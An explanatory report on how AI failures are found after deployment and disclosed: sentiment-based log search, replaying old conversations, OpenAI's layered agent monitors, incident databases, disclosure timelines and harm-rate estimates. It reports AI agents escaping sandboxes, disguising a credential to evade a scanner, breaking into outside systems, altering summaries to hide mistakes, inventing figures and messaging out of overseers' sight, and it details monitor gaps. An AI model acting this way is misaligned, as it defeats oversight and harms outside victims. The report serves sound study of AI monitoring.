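*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to find failures that nobody had thought to look for. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. For each one, a model judges whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and gives evidence from the conversation. The models then group the problems by theme.

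Conversations with falling sentiment were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Some of the cases would have been hard to find in other ways. One user had felt a strong earthquake, but ChatGPT, relying on outdated sources, insisted there had been no recent earthquake in the area. Another waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do. A third worded a request for a spreadsheet macro ambiguously and received one that deleted entire rows. Nobody could have recognised this mistake from the code alone, because it depended on what the user meant.

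The judges also reproduced differences between models that OpenAI already knew about from user feedback and its own tests, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone compared with GPT-4o. Sheahan compared the judges' severity scores, from 0 to 7, with labels from human experts and found that newer judges came closer, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. The test set contained a higher proportion of bad behaviour than real traffic does, so the same judge would raise more false alarms per genuine problem in everyday use.

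A doubled rate doesn't mean that the search finds most failures. If 5% of conversations show falling sentiment, and 2% of these contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, the search would cover only about a tenth of all violations. It would also miss people satisfied with bad advice. Harbour's user was happy to hear that the tax deadline didn't apply to her, and she had no reason to be upset until June.

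### User reports and threat intelligence

Complaints are slow and patchy, but they can describe harm that conversation logs don't contain, such as a penalty or an injury. A company can also use complaints to check its monitors. If a monitor flagged only 30 of 50 genuine failures that users reported, it probably misses many others. Flagging all 50 would be less informative, because people mostly report failures that are easy to see.

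Threat intelligence is the investigation of people who deliberately abuse a system. Investigators usually start from a lead, such as a suspicious account, a tip from another company or a web address from a known fraud. They then look for related accounts, for instance ones that share payment details or send similar prompts. The result is a detailed account of a few operations, as in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

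A single conversation can leave it unclear whether the problem is misuse by a user or misbehaviour by the model. In one case from Sheahan's study, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly intense messages asking someone for a gift card. ChatGPT had earlier warned the user against asking for money, but it wrote the message. The judge found the conversation only because it read the pleas as signs of the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". If the user was running a scam, closing the account might be the right response, whereas a model that is too willing to help needs more training.

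### Replaying old conversations on a new model

Old conversations can also help a company forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations from an earlier model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. They can then estimate how often a given kind of bad reply will occur and, after release, compare the estimate with the actual rate. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026).

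The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a test of replay on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data from real use, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards. They analysed the three older models in retrospect. In categories whose rates changed substantially from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is close to chance. One reason may be that models recognised the standard tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time.

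The 92% figure covers only categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and a developer can't know in advance which ones those will be. The results across all categories were more mixed, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog summary of the work. It gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of about ten. That accuracy could be enough to show that a common problem is getting worse, but Harbour's company couldn't use it to promise a particular rate of dosing errors.

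Replay stops at the new model's reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded or where the conversation would have gone. Old conversations also come from people who used the old model, so if the next version of Harbour can read bank statements, few of last quarter's conversations will show how people use that feature.

### Testing from the outside

People outside the company can't examine its conversations, but they can ask the system questions. A consumer group could send Harbour the same 1,000 tax questions every Monday and record the answers. If 40 answers were wrong one week and 70 the next, the increase probably wouldn't be due to chance, though a group that tests every week for years will see some false alarms. Repeating the same test is one of the few ways outsiders can detect drift or an unannounced update.

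In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

Results like theirs are easy to misread. The formatting marks broke an automated pipeline, but the code inside them might have been fine. An early version of the study tested models only on prime numbers, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model could do well by answering "prime" every time. If it then switched to answering "not prime" every time, it would seem to have lost a skill it never had. The researchers later added composite numbers. Outside testers can reliably show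 that answers have changed, but they need a balanced set of questions to tell whether the system has become worse.

Harbour's company could also have changed something other than the model, such as its hidden instructions, its search tool or a safety filter. Testers would see the same drop in accuracy in each case. Testers may also be using a different product from the one customers use, because companies often offer programmers a separate interface from the public app. If testers reuse the same questions for long enough, the questions may end up in a model's training data, which would make the system look better than it is.

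### Monitoring a whole run

Agents are harder to monitor because an agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone watching. OpenAI runs a monitor over its employees' coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 interactions set off moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest level of severity. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but only shows that it catches problems an employee would notice. A reader of the LessWrong version of OpenAI's disclosure, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, asked for a breakdown of behaviours by frequency, from common to never observed, and worried about the tradeoffs of publishing the exact monitoring rate.

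OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a gap in the company's controls that appeared during limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and submitted the results to GitHub.

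In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that approves or blocks single actions may miss the problem. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines the whole run and can stop it to ask the user to review it.

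To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier cases of model misbehaviour. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged all the misses to be low in severity. The misses included the model trying, without good reason, to access other employees' computing resources, which some readers would rate as more severe. The company also admits that a replayed agent may not repeat its original behaviour, because the agent's choices are partly random and staff can't recreate its environment exactly. A replay without incident could therefore mean either that the monitor worked or that the model behaved better the second time.

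OpenAI's 20 July 2026 post reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since the model returned several weeks earlier. Earlier that month, agents in a different part of the company had broken into Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's layered system

The break-in began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were off, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which the company published on 29 October, describes a much larger monitoring system with four layers, each of which uses more resources than the one below it.

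Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible, even though this causes many false alarms. The company is still finding out whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced training runs and employees' use of the coding agent Codex go straight to layer 1.

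In layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For training runs and internal Codex use, it does so after each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. In layer 2, an investigating agent can read the full history and run code in isolation to reconstruct what happened. One version looks for security incidents that need a quick response, and another looks for behaviour researchers should study. Layer 3 applies to sensitive work and compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person.

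OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through this system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, as Business Today also reports. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in.

OpenAI ran this replay on a case it already knew, after strengthening the system in response to it. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. The result also doesn't show how often the monitors flag harmless work, which partly determines whether people act on alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool warned the company on 27 June, before the breach, and that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI accepts in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have led to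 a faster response.

False alarms still limit how OpenAI responds to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training can wake staff at any hour. Alerts from other work reach staff during working hours, and such alerts are turned off for internal Codex traffic. The July incident began in evaluations, which seem to come under the working-hours rule. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday might then wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is longer than the 30-hour lead in the replay. OpenAI can pause some work automatically after a critical alert, and it is developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses such an alert within 30 minutes.

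A case from September is better evidence because it happened live. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. By comparison, Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian report on six other incidents, describes one from 18 July that OpenAI discovered on 9 August and one from 15 May that it discovered ten days later. But the September case is a single success, and a company can't list the escapes its monitors missed. It also happened in training, so it is only indirect evidence of how well monitoring works on systems in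 everyday use.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It gave no detection rates in its post, but reported that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than ones built on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Sol's lead came partly from instructions that staff had optimised for it.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, tested the older system for three weeks from 21 July and published a summary on 22 October. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system skipped certain points in a run. Other flaws let an agent delay or avoid a review. OpenAI says that it has fixed most of the flaws and is still working on one. METR originally wrote that all of them were fixed, and corrected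 its notice on 29 October. The testers described the exercise as a pilot in which OpenAI could remove confidential information, and they did not examine the expanded system.

OpenAI can aim for a monitored share of 100% and reach only 90% without knowing it. Suppose Harbour's company had the same gap with its internal agents, and its monitor found 18 incidents. If the unreviewed tenth was like the rest, the true number would be about 20. If the unreviewed tenth came from the longest runs, where an agent has more chances to go wrong, the true number could be far higher. Readers could not see the difference between the incidents found and the true number if a report gave only the number 18.

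Monitoring can also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. If a company lowers a model's reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide that reasoning and continue the misconduct. OpenAI has seen this happen in its research, so when a training example triggers a monitor, the company does not change the reward and keeps the example in the training data. OpenAI also says that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals, which could make that reasoning less reliable for monitoring over time.

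Outsiders may soon know more about how OpenAI monitors its models. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months, with access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flag. Apollo will assess whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards during internal use, and whether the monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be redacted, but cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

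### Limits that better monitors can't remove

A company can't monitor data that it has no right to examine or no longer has. OpenAI's search for falling sentiment covers only users whose settings allow it. If people who discuss illness or debt are more likely to opt out, the search will underrepresent some of the conversations that matter most for safety, and OpenAI can't easily measure by how much.

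Limits on data retention can also make monitoring harder. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps none of their data, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's external monitor respects these agreements even though it can have less context as a result. Deleting conversations can hinder monitoring of ordinary products too. If Harbour's company deleted conversations after 90 days, the record of the tax advice from 10 March would disappear on 8 June, the day before the user learned of her penalty. Staff could not check what Harbour had told her or look for other people who had received the same wrong answer. Keeping everything for years would solve this, but it would create a large store of people's medical and financial secrets. One compromise is to keep a small random sample for longer, with users' consent and strict limits on access.

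OpenAI monitors outside customers less closely than its own staff. Its customer monitoring covers tool use by models that have crossed the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach a model, it covers requests with tools on one service but not on Chat Completions. The system can pause a conversation and, if a business has set this up, alert the customer's own security team. It doesn't routinely send cases to people at OpenAI. The customer may therefore be the only one who knows whether an alert was serious, and the case won't appear in OpenAI's figures unless the customer reports back.

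If Harbour runs on another company's model, Harbour's company usually can't see the activations, so it has to trust the model's provider to run any probes. The forum post *Rogue AI agents* points out that companies running an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can build their own probes. Its writers do this kind of work, so they have a reason to promote it. But a user who removes the safeguards is unlikely to install a monitor, and where there is no central host, the developer can't report what share of use is monitored.

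## How are AI incidents recorded and disclosed?

Companies use monitoring to find problems in their own systems. Everyone else learns about a failure either from the company or from a public database. The main databases consist mostly of news stories and include few of the failures that occur.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and its entry in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, record it, and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report, and the case has to fit their definition. Harbour's user noticed her tax penalty and connected it with the assistant, but she complained only to the company. The company has no reason to tell a journalist, so her case would probably not reach a public database.

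The losses at each stage multiply. As a hypothetical example, if half of the cases passed each stage, only one in 64 would reach the database. Media attention therefore has a large effect on the count. If journalists became more interested in chatbots and twice as many cases became news, the database would record twice as many incidents even if chatbots had done no more harm.

An AI incident is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously connected with AI, and if the victim speaks English and can complain publicly. Slow harms that affect many people a little are rarely recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody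 identifies the pattern.

### Two databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic article or a social media post. Human editors decide whether each report describes an incident and group reports on the same event under one title. Their guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents.

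The database depends a good deal on what a small group of volunteers reads. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of those who corresponded with the database's staff said they submit articles they happen to read, though some also use keyword alerts or translation software.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically collects reports of AI incidents from the news. A news-tracking platform supplies clusters of articles about the same AI-related event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to one of several listed harms, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. At one point in 2026, AIM held 9,218 incidents and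 5,312 hazards.

AIM has more than six times as many incidents as the AIID, partly because of how it counts them. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on 16 July, and OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on it on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). AIM could easily record the break-in twice. It also includes trend pieces that describe no particular event. The AIID's editors sometimes undercount by grouping related events under one title.

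Mengesha and colleagues still treat both databases as a lower bound on most kinds of harm, because so many cases never become news. This is reasonable for totals, but comparisons between years are less reliable because the share of cases that become news can also change.

### What counts as one incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ most over whether someone must have been harmed, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

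| Source | What counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Count |
| OECD | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Recorded separately, as hazards |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public collection | A public event, such as a disruption or loss, that causes or could cause harm | Count |
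| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Do not count |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Four kinds of event, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | Count only for some deception by a model |

New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, adopts California's definition. An earlier version had used thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

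People who agree on the definition of an incident can still count incidents differently. If Harbour's mistake about the tax deadline cost 10,000 people money, one analyst might record a single incident, because one fault caused all the penalties, and another might record 10,000. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, along with how to decide when an incident begins and ends. The European Commission's template for serious incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but does not formally define them, so the end date could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

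Some classifications group incidents by technical cause and others by the resulting harm. The AIID hosts several of each, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. This is sensible, but nobody has applied any of the classifications to the whole database, so users can't use them to find what share of all 1,460 incidents involved, say, damage to health.

### From raw counts to a trend

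Mengesha and colleagues tested whether such records could show a trend by working through their question on chatbots and self-harm for people in the US who sought support in 2024 and 2025. They searched both databases and built an estimate from other sources.

They first estimated that the number of people in the US who use a chatbot each week had grown from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to all chatbots to estimate exposure. They then used OpenAI's grades of its own models to estimate that 60% of these conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

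| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Separate cases left in AIM after removing duplicates and trend pieces | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
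| Estimated share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | Fell by almost half |

AIM's entries rose almost tenfold while the estimated rate of harmful replies fell by nearly half. The researchers call this trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure grows while harm per use falls. Their other categories are "escalating" (exposure and harm per use both rise), "concentrating" (fewer people are exposed, but with worse results) and "receding" (neither gets worse). The number of harmful replies can still grow under a "mitigating" trend, and here the estimate rose by 1.6 million.

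To test how firmly the figures supported this category, they also assigned each estimate a margin of error, drew many random values within those margins and counted how many results fell into each category. About 59% of the draws came out as mitigating, 32% were too close to call and 10% were escalating. The researchers chose the margins by judgement, so the reliability of these percentages depends on how reasonable the margins are.

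The larger weakness is that the estimate relies heavily on data from one company. OpenAI measured the 0.15% in 2025, and the researchers applied it to both years and to every other chatbot. OpenAI's grades came from "challenging" conversations, so the estimate that 60% of all such conversations include a harmful reply is probably too high. The reported improvement also relies on OpenAI's assessment of its own newer models. Companion apps that play a character are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so their rates could be very different.

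The AIID search also shows that a company's disclosures can raise its count of recorded cases. The matching entries for 2024 recorded two harmed people, while those for 2025 implied between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two entries account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, so Gemini's count could not rise by thousands in this way.

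Deliberate attacks were even harder to assess. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and most failed ones go unreported. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure that doesn't show how many people the fraudsters targeted.

### Looking for signs of monitoring

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AIID to ask whether companies whose systems had failed appeared to be monitoring them. They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, misinformation and other cases that didn't fit, which left 480. They then used software to search the reports for keywords on topics such as monitoring, recalls and official notifications, and compared the results with provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data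 protection law (the GDPR) and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

The researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires in 77.1% of the incidents. Companies' own monitoring revealed only 24 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. Of the 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. The researchers conclude that companies should prioritize internal monitoring.

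Their figures don't show that companies broke the law. Articles 72 and 73 applied from August 2026 at the earliest, and the researchers' copy of the database was smaller than the one Mengesha and colleagues described in mid-2026, so the incidents almost certainly happened before the articles applied. A news story may also leave out monitoring that did take place. The researchers treated such omissions inconsistently. They mostly coded them as non-compliance under the AI Act, but under the GDPR they coded 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence.

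The comparison between the two groups is also partly circular. The researchers judged compliance with Article 72 by both the monitoring keywords and how each incident came to light, so an incident that a company found itself would tend to score better by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the small number of such incidents and the likelihood that the AIID misses problems that companies find and fix quietly. They also leave checking the software's coding against expert judgement to future work.

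A company's internal records can differ greatly from public ones. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and others (2025) on faults in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. The two results are compatible because a cloud provider logs routine faults that would never make the news, while the AIID mostly contains failures that someone outside the company noticed.

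Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and five clearly described how they would respond to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explained how others could trace an output or incident back to their systems. These counts cover only written policies, and the companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

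### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Companies hold information that never reaches the news, so the public record depends heavily on what they choose to publish. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures of misaligned behaviour had been "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could report several cases together, or added them to the system card for a new model. It published a more systematic approach on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

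Under the framework, any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. Investigators then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** the case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
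- **Minor investigation:** the case needs more technical review, and the target is 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** the case is complex and may involve notifying outsiders or a wider safety review. It has no fixed timetable.

Twelve business days is about 16 calendar days. OpenAI published six reports with the framework, on cases it had known about for much longer than that. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company discovered one on 9 August, another on 9 July and at least two on 25 May, so it took between 38 and 114 days to publish them. The new targets would shorten this considerably, but they apply only after an employee has noticed and flagged something.

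In one case, an unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During training, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol altered their summaries to hide mistakes. Another model found an exposed access key while looking up earnings figures for a California county and used the key without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and presented them as real. Another uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source, and groups of agents used public sites to pass messages or share files.

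OpenAI warned readers not to use these individual instances to judge how often misalignment occurs. The warning is justified because the 27 altered summaries don't give a rate unless readers also know how many summaries staff checked. The company also decides which cases to publish, so a rise in reports wouldn't show that its models were behaving worse.

The framework is weakest on the most serious cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen under the larger-investigation track, which has no deadline (Varghese, Reuters, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*). Having no deadline is reasonable for some cases, because complex ones often involve other companies whose systems and secrets are at stake. But the people who investigate a case also choose its track, so a company under pressure could put an embarrassing case on the track with no deadline.

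The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until then, OpenAI's staff decide which cases to make public.

### The US government's definition

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order directs US agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

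The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may limit the agents' task or keep humans in charge of it. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system is the target. The agencies separately define a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

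This definition would probably cover the posts on the German wiki, because it requires no death, injury or financial loss. It wouldn't cover Harbour's wrong answer about the tax deadline, because the assistant stayed within its task. The definition is therefore useful for agents that go beyond their limits, but poor for most of the harm a chat assistant can do.

An action counts as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If one of Harbour's internal agents deletes customer records on its own, the company has a control incident, but not if the agent was following instructions hidden in a malicious web page, a technique called prompt injection. The customers lose the same records either way, and the company may need weeks of investigation to find out which happened.

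TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises this exclusion. It also points out that the practices address organisations that train or evaluate agents, while the organisations that agents break into usually do neither. The writer co-founded Mitiga, which sells security services, so he has an interest in stressing the danger to ordinary businesses. The criticism still seems fair, because a hospital whose records an agent has opened needs to know what to do, whatever caused the agent to open them.

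The last few practices concern reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should meet any legal duties, voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, tell the public "as early as feasible". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also intends to update its main guide to incident response and may add a part on misuse and malfunction, which might eventually cover cases like the tax penalty.

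### How long disclosure took

The time between an incident and its disclosure includes the time the company takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to publish. The table shows these separately for several cases disclosed in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces the first three Anthropic incidents back to April. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) covers the fourth.

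| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; detailed reports on 26 August |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | 2026 | Weeks before it became public | Before 16 September |
| OpenAI agents breach Australia's Medicare portal | 84 days before OpenAI told Australia | During those 84 days | To Australia on day 84 |
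| Claude models break into outside systems during Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July for three incidents | Three on 30 July; a fourth in early September |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 28 September or later |
| An OpenAI research model alters its task summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September |
| An OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September |

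Much of the delay comes from slow discovery. OpenAI took 22 days to notice the altered summaries, and the false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days. The uploaded file appears to have gone unnoticed for more than 200 days, since The Indian Express dates an episode matching that description to October 2025 and Financial Express puts the discovery on 25 May. OpenAI described the six cases as behaviour it had observed in the last six months, counting from when it discovered them. Readers could wrongly conclude that all six happened in that period, when at least the uploaded file case appears to be older.

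Other delays came after discovery. OpenAI took 38 days to disclose the altered summaries and 114 days to disclose the uploaded file. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

A company that waits for victims to complain will mostly hear from those best equipped to defend themselves. Hugging Face was unusual in having the skill to detect the attack and disclose it publicly within days, before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own agents. The Philadelphia police had little reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip.

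Totals of company disclosures are no more reliable than totals from the databases. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but the writer puts the true number of incidents at more than 80 by his own tally. The two numbers may be consistent, because one account can describe several incidents, as Anthropic's did on 30 July.

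### Early and incomplete, or late and complete

Companies have good reasons to wait before publishing. Early accounts are often wrong, and METR had to correct even its short notice about OpenAI's older monitoring system. A hasty report can also reveal confidential details about a victim, or a weakness that attackers could use before the company has fixed it.

Waiting is much harder to justify when somebody outside the company needs to act. Suppose a hospital keeps its access logs for 60 days and an AI company tells it about a breach after 84 days. The hospital can no longer check which patients' records the agent opened, and even a thorough report from the AI company may not answer that question. It would have been more useful for the company to send one sentence in the first week, giving the date the agent entered the system and saying that the company didn't yet know what it had read.

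OpenAI says that published examples may also help other developers find similar problems in their own models, and it now plans to publish even before it has fully fixed the behaviour. The risk of publishing this early is small when a model has altered its own summaries, but larger when an agent has found a way past a security control that other companies also use. In that case, the developer could tell those companies privately before it publishes.

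Sidhu and colleagues propose a way of reporting that makes early disclosure less misleading. The company marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and gives all reports on the same case one identification number. It also labels each statement as known, estimated or unknown. The initial report needs to include only what a company can reasonably provide at that stage, such as the system involved, the type of harm, a rough count of those affected and the suspected cause.

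Suppose a hospital tells Harbour's company that a patient took too much of a medicine after using the assistant. Within a week, the company could publish a report saying that Harbour recommended an unsafe dose (known), that one person was affected (estimated), and that she may or may not have followed the advice (unknown). Two months later, the company learns that she had taken the tablets before she asked. It then moves the case from its list of harms to its list of dangerous replies and issues a final report under the same number, so that readers can see what changed and why.

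These reports could make the public databases less accurate unless the people who run them use the identification numbers. If newspapers covered the initial and final reports two months apart, AIM could count one case as two incidents because of its four-day window. The correction would probably also get less coverage than the original story, leaving many people believing that Harbour had put a patient in hospital.

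The same approach would suit OpenAI's larger investigations. Even in a complex case, the company could publish a short notice within six business days and take as long as it needed over the full account. It would still have to leave out anything that put a victim at risk. Its current deadlines cover the simpler cases, and cases involving outsiders are the most likely to have no deadline.

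## How is a provisional harm rate calculated and revised?

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure. Harbour's company can count its conversations exactly, but it can only estimate how many went wrong, because its software mislabels some conversations, some failures are too rare to turn up in a sample, and many complaints come in after the coverage date. Statisticians have methods for handling these problems, mostly borrowed from medicine and insurance, but each adds some uncertainty.

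Suppose Harbour has grown, and people hold 100 million conversations with it between 1 July and 30 September. For that quarter, the company wants to publish the share of conversations in which Harbour recommended an unsafe dose of a medicine and the number of confirmed incidents in which a user came to harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, the coverage date is 30 September.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

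The company draws 200,000 conversations at random and runs a classifier over them. The classifier flags 280, a raw rate of 0.14%. Applied to the whole service, that rate would give 140,000 unsafe conversations, an estimate that is nearly three times too high.

The classifier's sensitivity, the share of unsafe conversations it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of safe conversations it does not flag, is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags one safe conversation in 1,000. Nearly all of the 200,000 conversations in the sample are safe, so about 200 of the 280 flags are false alarms. The other 80 are four fifths of the unsafe conversations, so the sample contains about 100 unsafe conversations, or 0.05%.

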